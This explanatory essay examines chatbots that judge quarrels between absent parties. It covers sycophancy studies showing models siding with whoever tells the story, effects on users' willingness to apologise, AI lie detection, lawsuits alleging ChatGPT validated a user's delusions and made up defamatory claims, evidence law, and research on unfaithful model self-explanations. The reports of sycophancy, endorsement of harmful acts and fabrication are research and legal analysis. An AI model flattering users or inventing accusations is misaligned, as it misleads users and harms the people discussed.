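When someone asks a chatbot whether their partner is lying, or whether their sister was wrong to miss a wedding, the chatbot has only one person's account of the quarrel. The user often has no record to check the answer against, whereas a user who asks a chatbot to name a masked man can check the answer against a court file or a news report.

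### What the user leaves out

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) gives two versions of the same quarrel. In one, a 15-year-old asks whether it was wrong to get angry at their mother, who had left to get drinks at a sports bar without making dinner. In the other, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go out for "a much-needed night with my coworkers" without making dinner for her child and the child's cousin. Each verdict cleared the person who asked.

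Both versions agree that the mother went out and made no dinner, but "drinks at a sports bar" makes the evening sound selfish, and "much-needed" makes it sound deserved. In a real quarrel, the two would also choose different facts. Suppose the mother had left money for a pizza, which the teenager doesn't mention, and it was her fourth night out that week, which she doesn't mention. A fair adviser who heard only one version would probably side with the person who told it. A more capable chatbot would have the same trouble, because it couldn't learn about the pizza money from the teenager's account.

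People can mislead a chatbot about a dispute without lying. They know their own reasons but have to guess at everyone else's, and they may not know a fact that would change the verdict. They also choose which messages to share, and a screenshot that starts with a partner's insult leaves out whatever came before it.

The user's labels can also affect a chatbot's answer. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models 3,777 statements from a Reddit advice forum, each resting on an assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". The models left the assumption unchallenged 86% of the time. One person wrote of having "a psycho girlfriend" and said nothing else about her. GPT-5 asked what had been happening, while a model from Alibaba replied that the user might be experiencing "some concerning behaviors from your girlfriend".

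A friend who hears one side of a quarrel has the same problem, but may have met the girlfriend and may have to face her afterwards. Cheng and colleagues point out that this kind of accountability, which a chatbot lacks, restrains human advisers.

### Asking from both sides

The missing facts would be a problem even for an impartial chatbot. Chatbots also tend to agree with or flatter the person they are talking to, which researchers call *sycophancy*. In a quarrel, this usually means taking the user's side.

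Much of the research uses posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases.

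That figure alone doesn't prove sycophancy, because a model might have different morals from Reddit's voters. ELEPHANT therefore tested models on both sides of 1,591 disputes in which the forum had sided with the poster. GPT-4o rewrote each post from the other person's point of view, and each model judged the two versions separately. A model that only had unusual morals should side with the same person both times. On average, the models cleared whoever was telling the story in both versions in 48% of the pairs.

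A similar test on opinions shows why the second question matters. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed 90% of the time when the user said books are better than movies, and disagreed about as often when the user preferred movies. Together, the results show a fairly stable preference for books, though the first alone would look like flattery.

The two-sided test has its own weaknesses. The models could answer only that the user was or wasn't in the wrong, so the only way to say that nobody was at fault was to clear both people. Wang's *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Counting only the pairs with faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial.

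Lost details make the test a worse measure of flattery, but they may make it more realistic, since people at fault often leave out the damning part. The test is meant to keep the facts the same in both versions, but real couples give different facts, so even a model that passed perfectly could side with both partners.

### Newer models and consumer apps

Klem and Peters repeated the two-sided test in May 2026 on 1,000 of the same pairs, using the models through both developer interfaces and the ordinary apps. The table shows how often each model cleared both sides. The 2025 figures also come from developer interfaces.

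| Company | Models tested in 2025 | Models tested in 2026, developer interface | The same 2026 models, consumer app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash: 15% | Gemini 3 Flash: 11% | 21% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 15% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 22% | 38% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 40%; GPT-5: 22% | ChatGPT-5.3: 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3: 65% | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: 82% | 43% |

The effect had not clearly shrunk in newer models. OpenAI's models improved a lot between GPT-4o and GPT-5 and then barely changed, while Anthropic's and DeepSeek's newer models did worse than their older ones. The figures may not hold for the stronger models these companies have released since May.

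Three of the four models also took the user's side much more often in the app, which is where most people ask about their relationships. ChatGPT's rate more than doubled. The study can't show why, but Klem and Peters suggest that companies give their apps extra instructions to be warm and supportive. DeepSeek took the user's side less often in the app. Klem and Peters wonder whether Chinese norms of social harmony explain this, but that seems doubtful to me because the same company's model behaved so differently through the two channels.

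Asking again is unlikely to expose the problem. When the researchers put each pair to the apps three times, 91% of the pairs got the same result every time.

Chatbots may judge disputes somewhat better when they reason more before answering. Wang found that DeepSeek R1, which works through a problem step by step, cleared both sides in 49% of pairs, compared with 66% for DeepSeek-V3.

A chatbot may side with the user more as the conversation goes on. In *Sweet Talkers* (2026), Choi, Hao and colleagues gave GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash 2,400 requests for romantic advice and followed each answer with "Are you sure?" In their second answers, the models accepted the user's premises and moral position more often, though Gemini's acceptance of the moral position rose by much less. The evidence is rather weak because the automated scores for accepting premises often differed from the researchers'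 own.

### How much a favourable verdict is worth

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the ELEPHANT study, tested eight models on 4,000 posts from the same forum, half of them by people the forum had judged to be at fault. GPT-4o cleared 95% of the posters who were not at fault by the forum's standard, and 52% of those who were. It was therefore only about 1.8 times as likely to clear a poster who was not at fault as one who was, and this figure is an estimate of the likelihood ratio of its verdict.

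GPT-4o's criticism was much stronger evidence. It blamed 48% of the posters who were at fault and 5% of those who weren't, a ratio of nearly 10. People should probably take it seriously when a chatbot that tends to flatter them says they behaved badly.

This doesn't hold for every chatbot. Gemini 1.5 Flash blamed people more readily, including 47% of those the forum had cleared. As a result, its criticism had a ratio of only 1.7, though its favourable verdicts had a ratio of 2.9, better than GPT-4o's. Both models are old, and their verdicts were scored against a Reddit comment rather than the truth about the quarrel.

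The verdict may also depend on who the absent person is. In the same study, the models wrongly cleared posters more often than average when the post mentioned a husband or boyfriend, and were more likely to correctly blame the poster when it mentioned a wife or girlfriend. A man whose girlfriend asks about him may therefore be at more risk of unfair blame than a woman whose boyfriend asks about her, at least from those models.

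### What flattering advice does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test whether a biased verdict affects users. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit's voters had judged their side to be wrong. They then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had set up the chatbot either to flatter them or not to.

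Afterwards, the participants rated how much they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table compares those who got flattering advice with those who got non-flattering advice.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a machine-like reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
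| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own past dispute, discussed in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest for real disputes, where people could compare the chatbot's opinion with their own memories. In that experiment, flattery raised people's belief that they were right by about one point on a seven-point scale and lowered their willingness to make amends by about half a point. These differences appeared after a single conversation, but the researchers measured intentions, not whether anyone apologised. They also compared two chatbots, so part of the gap may come from the less flattering one persuading people to apologise.

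Not every missing apology was necessarily a loss. In the live chats, nobody had asked the other person what happened, and some participants may have been in the right. The imagined disputes are clearer, because readers of the original posts had agreed that the participants' side was wrong.

Neither a warm tone nor the label "AI" significantly changed the effect, so telling people that the advice comes from a machine seems unlikely to protect the absent party. The effect was stronger among people who considered the adviser more objective. This is unfortunate because a chatbot's apparent neutrality is one reason to consult it about a quarrel.

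One possible explanation is that flattering advice leaves out the other person. In the preprint of the same paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the flattering chatbot's replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view.

Participants still rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Developers who train models on such ratings may therefore teach them to flatter. The ELEPHANT paper found some evidence of this in existing training data, where the answers people preferred were more emotionally validating than those they rejected.

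### Can a language model tell who is lying?

Some users ask a narrower question, such as whether a partner's message about last night is true. People are poor at judging this. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of experiments with more than 24,000 judges, who were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of truthful statements but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they were told (*truth bias*). They also mistook 39% of truthful statements for lies, so they were only 1.2 times as likely to call a statement a lie when it was one as when it was true (a likelihood ratio of 47 ÷ 39).

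Language models can do better on material like their training data. In *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models* (2023), Loconte, Russo and colleagues trained a small Google model on true and false written statements about people's opinions, memories and plans. The model then judged new statements of these kinds correctly about 79% of the time. When the researchers left one kind out of the training and tested the model on it, accuracy fell to around chance. A couple's text messages would also be a kind of material the model wasn't trained on.

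General-purpose models can be too trusting or too suspicious. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash judge whether people were lying in 12 experiments. When people described their feelings about friends, the model was right 57.7% of the time and believed most of them. In interviews about cheating, it identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truthful answers, so it accused about 80% of the honest people. Liars were less than 1.1 times as likely as honest people to be accused.

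Newer models may be more accurate, but some lies can't be detected from the text alone. "I was at work until nine" reads the same whether or not it is true. A longer story may contain a contradiction that a chatbot can point out and the user can check, but honest people also misremember times and contradict themselves. The partner's shift record would be far better evidence than the style of the message.

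### When a chatbot endorses a false suspicion

On 5 August 2025, police in Greenwich, Connecticut, found the bodies of Suzanne Adams, 83, and her son Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56. The medical examiner ruled her death a homicide and his a suicide. In December, Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the killing.

The rest of the estate's case consists of allegations. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told Soelberg that his mother was watching him and supported his belief that a printer in their home was a surveillance device. It also allegedly went along with his suspicion that she and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's air vents. Soelberg had posted videos of some of his conversations with ChatGPT, so the estate's word is not the only evidence of what it told him. Whether its answers led him to kill his mother is harder to establish. He reportedly had a long history of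 psychological problems, and the conversations he posted don't show him discussing a plan to kill her. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it would review the filings.

If the complaint is right, this was worse than hearing one side of a quarrel, because Soelberg was reporting delusions and the chatbot treated them as discoveries about Adams. She lived in the same house and could have explained the printer, but she was not part of the conversation.

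A criminal case from the same month shows another way a chatbot can make things worse for people outside the conversation. A federal grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted a podcaster on charges of stalking and threatening more than ten women in several states. The indictment alleges that he called ChatGPT his therapist and best friend, and that it encouraged him to keep posting because his "haters" brought him attention. The indictment is an accusation against the man, not OpenAI. ChatGPT allegedly gave advice that suited him and left out what his behaviour was doing to the women. This differs from the alleged fault in the Adams suit, because ChatGPT is not alleged to have invented anything about them.

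In experiments, models have also affirmed openly harmful plans. Cheng and colleagues gave their 11 models 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as deceiving someone or forging a signature. On average, 47% of the replies that took a clear position endorsed the action.

### People who have only their own account

A chatbot should not doubt everyone who complains about a partner, because abuse often happens in private and many victims have no witness, recording or police report. If a chatbot asks a frightened woman to consider whether she is being fair to her husband, it may repeat what he has been telling her for years. She may also have turned to the chatbot because she expected other people not to believe her.

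Making a model more critical can cause this kind of harm. Cheng and colleagues added a request for direct advice, "even if critical", to the forum posts. GPT-4o then wrongly cleared 41% of the posters at fault, down from 52%, but it wrongly blamed 10% of those who had done nothing wrong by the forum's standard, up from 5%. Meta's Llama 4 Scout changed much more. It wrongly cleared only 8% of the posters at fault, down from 34%, but it wrongly blamed 77% of the others, up from 38%. A model like that would protect absent parties mainly by blaming most people who ask for advice, whether or not they were at fault.

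Vague advice can fail a victim too. In one of the study's examples, a user wrote about a boyfriend who seemed to lie constantly and had taken the user's medication. A human adviser recommended ending the relationship, while GPT-4o suggested open communication and professional help. GPT-4o's answer is fairer to the boyfriend, who might have told the story differently, but it could keep someone in a dangerous relationship for longer.

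Believing every user isn't safe either, because abusers also ask for advice. A controlling husband may sincerely describe himself as the victim of a cold and secretive wife. She isn't there to give her side, and if the chatbot agrees with him, he may search her phone next.

How much evidence a user needs depends partly on what they plan to do. If a woman says her husband hits her, a chatbot can give her the number of a shelter and help her plan a safe way to leave without judging whether he did it. If her account is wrong, this help would do him little harm. A message telling his employer that he is violent could get him fired, and the chatbot's agreement with her would add almost nothing to the evidence for sending it.

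## How much weight do people give a chatbot's statement, and how much does it deserve?

An employer who reads a claim that an employee is violent, along with a chatbot's agreement, has to decide how seriously to take it. No one tells the employer how much more likely the chatbot is to agree when such a claim is true than when it is false. The employer has the wording of the answer, perhaps some links, and perhaps a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. Experiments have tested how each of these affects what people believe, but they used exam questions and medical facts rather than accusations.

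### Confident wording and stated doubt

People tend to give a chatbot's answer too much credit. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed participants models' answers to test questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. The invented details in ChatGPT's story about Jonathan Turley probably made it more convincing too.

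A chatbot can reduce overreliance on its answers somewhat by expressing doubt. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though they still followed some of the wrong answers. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

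Expressions of doubt protect the absent party only if the model attaches them to the claims that are likely to be wrong. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that models seldom volunteered any doubt, even when they were wrong. When the models were asked to state their confidence, an average of 47% of their confident answers were wrong. The tests on anonymous texts showed that stated confidence is a good guide to accuracy for some current models but not for others. A reader who sees "I'm 90% sure it was him" would need to know how often that model is right when it gives that figure.

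### Links and warnings

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when the answers came with citations, even random ones. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, perhaps partly because suspicious people are more likely to check.

Another experiment was more encouraging. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested 308 people and found that explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. This result is compatible with the earlier experiment if links help mainly the people who open them. Even people who open a link may not catch the error if the chatbot has confused two people, as in Ashley MacIsaac's case.

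General warnings have a limited effect. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) had 400 people answer logic questions or estimate quantities in pictures, first alone and then with a model's advice. They tested a disclaimer and two other ways of discouraging blind reliance. These reduced people's reliance on wrong advice but generally did not make them better at telling when to follow the advice.

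This is roughly what one would expect, because a notice that appears under every answer can't help a reader tell true answers from false ones. It can only make the reader more sceptical of all answers, including the true ones.

In these experiments, the participants were trying to get the answer right for themselves. Someone who asks about a stranger's criminal record has less reason to be careful, because most mistakes harm the stranger. I suspect people rely on chatbots even more in those cases, but none of the four experiments on reliance tested this.

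### What a screenshot leaves out

The notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is usually on the page, often near the box where the user types, rather than in the answer, so copying the answer as text leaves it out. Someone who sends a screenshot can crop out the notice, and someone who quotes the verdict in an email may also omit the model's "I'm not sure, but".

The user can also leave out the question they asked, and this is often the more serious loss. Someone who sees only the answer "Yes, these messages suggest he is hiding something" can't tell whether the user pasted in two messages or two hundred, or asked the chatbot to list the signs of an affair. They also can't tell which model answered, or whether the user tried several times and kept the answer they liked.

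After a chatbot's claim has been passed along a few times, nobody may remember that a chatbot was involved. Something like this happened at West Midlands Police, whose chief constable told MPs that the force did not use AI. A person who receives a chatbot's claim about someone should ask for the whole conversation, including the question. It may show that the question determined the answer, though it won't show whether the claim is true.

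### Why a chatbot makes a poor witness

Courts have long had to weigh statements by people who may be wrong. Their main tool is cross-examination, in which the other side's lawyer questions the witness in front of the judge or jury. The lawyer can ask how the witness knows, how good the light was and whether they have a grudge. Witnesses also risk prison if they lie under oath.

A chatbot will also answer questions about an accusation it has made, but it is not under oath, and its answers are newly generated text rather than testimony about how it reached the accusation. If a lawyer types "Are you sure?" and the chatbot retracts the accusation, this may show only that it tends to back down when challenged.

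A chatbot can also give different answers to the same question. ABA Journal's *When queried by judge, chatbot had less faith in its output* describes a case in Saratoga County, New York, in which an expert had used Microsoft Copilot to cross-check his calculations of lost value. In the decision, *Matter of Weber* (2024), Judge Jonathan Schopf says he asked Copilot the same investment question on three court computers and got three answers, ranging from about $948,000 to a little over $951,000. The expert could not remember what he had typed, so nobody could repeat his check.

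If a chatbot is asked whether a man committed a crime and answers "yes" on one computer and "no" on another, the party that wants a conviction can present only the "yes". This discrepancy is more serious than a 0.3% difference in a sum of money, which hardly matters.

Schopf also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court. It replied that legal calculations "need to meet strict standards". That reply isn't good evidence against Copilot, because a chatbot's cautious answer about its own reliability is no better supported than a confident one. The three different totals were much better evidence.

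The largest gap in the evidence is usually the chatbot's error rate. A court can ask how often a laboratory's drug test gives a false positive. But nobody has measured how often a given chatbot accuses innocent people when asked "Did this man do it?", and the company may replace the model before anyone can measure this.

### A gap in the rules

In American federal courts, an expert witness who relies on AI must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires testimony to be helpful, based on enough facts, and drawn from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably. Ordinary witnesses don't have to meet this standard. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises an article in which Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, argues that no rule squarely stops a victim or police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant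 was the culprit.

If a neighbour had reached that conclusion, the rule against *hearsay* would normally keep it out of evidence. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. The rule covers statements by people, and Bellin would extend it to statements by AI. Hearsay law already has many exceptions for statements that seem trustworthy enough, so extending it would not exclude everything an AI produces.

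The committee of judges and lawyers that drafts the federal evidence rules takes a different view. Its chair writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) that the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and an AI can't be cross-examined. This seems to me a better argument for excluding the statement than for not applying the hearsay rule. The usual reason for excluding an absent human witness's statement is that nobody can question them.

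internetcases' *Can generative AI turn hearsay into admissible evidence?* suggests that the answer may depend on where the output came from. A chatbot that restates what people wrote may be passing on hearsay, while output based only on statistical patterns may fall outside the definition. The consequence would be odd. A summary of a newspaper's report of a conviction could be hearsay, but a conviction that the model made up could escape the rule, although it is much worse evidence.

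### Proposed Rule 707

The committee's own solution was a new Rule 707. Under the first draft, if a "machine-generated" conclusion would count as expert testimony coming from a person, a party offering it without an expert would have to show that the evidence met the standard of Rule 702. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

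Supporters of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 want to stop parties from using a machine to get around the safeguards that apply to human experts. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows, Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* gives this as the College's reason for endorsing the rule. Some critics objected to borrowing the test for experts, but Grimm and Grossman (2026) replied that it is a tested and familiar way to judge whether technical evidence is reliable.

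Opponents of the rule disagree about what is wrong with it. The American Bar Association considers it redundant because the existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Washington Legal Foundation (2026) fears that it would encourage unreliable evidence, because setting conditions for using AI without an expert may look like an invitation to try. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this" in a letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

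They also disagree about whether there is a problem yet. A witness whose testimony is in a U.S. Courts (2026) hearing packet searched the case law in January 2026 and found no attempt to present a generative AI's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties are already presenting AI evidence without an expert, especially in criminal cases. Both could be right, because the two organizations may have meant other AI that the rule would cover, such as face recognition software run by someone who merely "pressed the button". Case law is also a poor record of ordinary trials, because a judge may admit a chatbot's answer without writing an opinion.

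In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule for now. It preferred a redraft that covers "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated. The redraft would require notice to the other side and, ordinarily, an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing tests that show a low error rate.

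The redraft would need a new round of public comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect within three years. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether it needs the rule, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

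The draft is still useful as a checklist. Under its accompanying note, judges should ask whether anyone has tested the system in circumstances like those of the case, whether independent evaluators have had access to it, and whether someone can reproduce the output. Gemini 4 Carbon's judgment that AI wrote an essay might pass some of these tests, because researchers have measured its false alarms on thousands of texts, but its opinion on whether a particular man is a thief would fail the first.

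But Rule 707 would leave out many of the claims that cause trouble, because it covers only conclusions that would count as expert testimony if a person gave them. "ChatGPT says he has a conviction for fraud" is closer to a rumour than to an expert opinion, so the rule arguably wouldn't apply, while Bellin's hearsay rule would. Neither proposal would bind the universities, employers and concert organisers who decide most of these cases.

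### What judges have accepted so far

Judges have mostly encountered chatbots in the work of expert witnesses. Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert’s Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* describes a product liability case in which a federal court in New York allowed the testimony of an expert who had consulted ChatGPT. He had based his report on decades of experience in manufacturing and engineering, and used ChatGPT only to confirm it after he had finished. The court accepted the expert's opinion rather than the chatbot's. ChatGPT's agreement added little, since chatbots tend to agree with the people who consult them.

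In August 2026, by contrast, a federal court in Tacoma excluded an expert whose report cited academic articles that an AI had made up, according to NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026). Mealey's *Magistrate Judge* (2026) reports that the next month, a federal magistrate judge in Florida rejected an AI-assisted translation of a text message. The translator had sent the message himself, so the court would have had to trust both an interested party and his software.

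No court in these rulings treated a chatbot's bare statement as proof of what someone had done. The closest attempt may be in a Texas lawsuit over a factory explosion, covered in CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*. The plaintiffs' lawyers claim that an expert for the manufacturer 3M used ChatGPT to create more than 80% of his report. One of his prompts began "Show how 3M is 0% at fault". A chatbot that follows this instruction will produce a case for 3M whether or not 3M was at fault, so the likelihood ratio of its conclusion is about 1. Clearing 3M would also shift blame to someone else, and the prompt includes no instruction to treat them fairly.

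### The chatbot's "admissions" in Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, an American activist and filmmaker, is suing Google in Delaware over false accusations, including sexual assault, that he says its chatbots made against him. Google does not contend that the accusations are true. Starbuck's complaint relies partly on the chatbots' answers to him to show how far the accusations had spread and why. Those answers included claims that Google's AI had given false information about him to 2,843,917 unique users and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people Google's executives disagree with politically.

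Google objected that most of Starbuck's complaint describes an AI that routinely makes things up about him, yet he asks the court to believe what it said about the number of users. Google also suggested that manipulative prompts had produced the statement about bias.

In July, the judge in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) refused to disregard either statement. Google had asked for the case to end before *discovery*, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions. When deciding such a request, a Delaware court accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations and considers only whether he could possibly win. Federal courts demand somewhat more, so a federal judge might have been less receptive.

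Adams said that for the number to be reliable, Google's AI would have to track the users it informs, count the false answers correctly, and have reported the total without improper manipulation by Starbuck. For the claim of bias to be reliable, the AI would have to understand its own programming, know from this that Google had designed it to defame people like Starbuck, and report that accurately. Adams called the theory of deliberate bias "sensational" but would not rule it out before any discovery, and said the court could reconsider the statement afterwards.

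The ruling therefore doesn't treat the statements as reliable, or even decide whether a jury could hear them. But the figure of 2.8 million users did affect the case. Starbuck had described two people who approached him after getting false answers, which was enough for the answers those two received. The figure allowed Adams to infer that people had seen the other answers too.

Google's objection is not quite a contradiction, since a witness can be wrong about one subject and right about another. Courts also take some statements more seriously when they hurt the person who makes them, because people don't usually invent damaging facts about themselves. That reasoning doesn't apply to a chatbot, which has no job or reputation to lose by saying "I was built to be biased."

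A better objection is that the chatbot probably had no way to know the number of false answers, just as ChatGPT had no record of who wrote the Texas students' essays. Even with access to other users' conversations, it could count the false answers only if a person or program had already identified them. The precision of 2,843,917 doesn't make the figure more credible, because language models produce exact numbers as easily as round ones.

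The statement about bias is also an accusation against Google's executives, who are not in the conversation. Unlike most absent parties, they have lawyers and the relevant records. Discovery may establish how many people received the false answers, which would make the chatbot's number unnecessary.

### What models can report about themselves

Research offers little evidence that a model can describe how it was built. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One process inside the model estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the one. It had apparently learned to explain addition from people's explanations, which did not match its own method.

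A model's explanation of its answer can also leave out what influenced it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern.

However, some evidence suggests that models can sometimes report accurately on themselves. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, trained models to make risky economic choices without describing the choices as risky. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, planted concepts in Claude's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the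 concept about 20% of the time. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

So Adams was right not to call the theory impossible. If Google had trained a model to disparage conservatives, the model might be able to report that it tends to do so. It could also quote an instruction to disparage them if Google had placed one in the text the model reads before each conversation. But Starbuck's chatbot also described the motives of Google's executives. A model could learn about those from documents, if it had any, but not by examining its own behaviour.

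There are also simpler explanations. Many people have publicly accused Google of political bias, so a model trained on web pages can repeat the accusation. A user who is angry about false answers may also ask why the chatbot is biased against him, which assumes what he wants to prove.

An outsider could test this fairly easily by putting Starbuck's questions to the same model on behalf of a left-wing activist, an athlete and someone who doesn't exist. If the answers contain a confession of deliberate bias against all of them, the confession Starbuck got has no value as evidence. A confession only in his case would be worth investigating, though it might still be a response to what people have written about him online.

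Defendants in a California copyright case made a similar argument in July 2026. *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that they told the judge a witness does not become an expert by asking ChatGPT whether an AI model had memorised certain works and repeating its answers. This is a party's argument, not a ruling, but it seems right. Researchers can test for memorisation directly by checking whether the model reproduces the works.

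### A test for the person who has to decide

A teacher, employer or organiser can't hold a hearing on the reliability of language models. They can ask three questions before acting against someone.

1. Can I trace the claim to a source other than the chatbot? The West Ham match fails here, because no fixture list or match report contains it. So does a chatbot's statement about its own design or its past conversations, unless the company's records confirm it.
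2. Have I read that source myself, and is it about this person? The articles behind the summary of Ashley MacIsaac's supposed crimes were real, and reading them with his identity in mind would have cleared him.
3. Has the person had a chance to answer, with enough detail to do so? Deloitte could rule out an accusation about its audits as soon as it saw which companies the academics had named. "We have concerns about your past" would have given it nothing to check.

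For a disputed essay or a quarrel, the source in the first question may be a set of drafts, a shift record or a witness. If no such source exists, the decision-maker has only a suspicion, even if the chatbot's reasoning was fluent.

The third question has exceptions. Someone who fears a violent partner should not have to raise the accusation with him before leaving, and an investigator may need to secure documents before a suspect learns of the inquiry. In those cases, the decision-maker can take protective steps that are easy to reverse and delay any penalty until the other person has answered.

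## Can the person accused sue for defamation in the United States?

A person who loses a job or a contract over a chatbot's false claim can sue in the United States for *defamation*, the legal wrong of harming someone's reputation with a false statement. Written defamation is called *libel*. Few people have sued. Eugene Volokh, the law professor whose question to ChatGPT produced the false story about Jonathan Turley, counts these lawsuits on his blog, and two fairly recent ones were the eighth and ninth in American courts (Reason's *Large Libel Models*). As of early December 2026, no court seems to have awarded damages in any of them, and no appeals court seems to have decided whether a company is liable for what its chatbot makes up. The rulings so far come from trial judges, mostly in cases that are far from over.

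### What the accused person has to prove

The rules vary by state, but the plaintiff generally has to prove a false statement of fact about them, publication, fault and harm. Chatbots complicate each of these.

The statement must be one that readers would take as fact. "He is a dreadful accountant" is an opinion, while "he has a conviction for fraud" is a factual claim. AI companies argue that readers shouldn't take a chatbot's output as fact because it comes with a warning. The statement must also be about the plaintiff, which depends on whom readers would understand it to describe. If a chatbot confuses two people and its summary attributes a stranger's convictions to a named musician, the statement is about the musician.

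In defamation law, *publication* means communicating a statement to at least one person other than its subject. Someone who discovers a false claim by asking a chatbot about themselves must therefore show that somebody else received it, which is hard without the company's records. A single other user may be enough if the company that runs the chatbot counts as the speaker, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*. OpenAI has disputed that a chatbot's answer is publication at all (Lambert, in *Defamation in the AI Age*).

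The fault a plaintiff must prove depends on whether the plaintiff is a private person or a public figure. A private person usually has to prove at least negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. A public figure has to prove *actual malice*, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The term does not refer to spite. The public figure must prove actual malice by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Some people are public figures only for a controversy in which they have played a part.

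It is unclear whose knowledge counts when a chatbot makes the statement. With a newspaper article, a court can ask what the reporter and the editor knew. A chatbot's sentence is usually new, so nobody at the company has read it before the user does. In *Starbuck v. Google*, Adams applied the rule that a plaintiff who sues an organisation must eventually prove that the people there who were responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. For a chatbot, those people could be the engineers who built it or the staff who handle complaints about it.

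The last requirement is harm, such as a lost job. Some states presume harm from certain serious accusations, a rule known as *defamation per se*. Others, including Tennessee, require evidence of harm.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. According to ChatGPT, the suit accused Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. Walters was not a party to the suit, and nobody had accused him of any of this. He sued OpenAI in Georgia.

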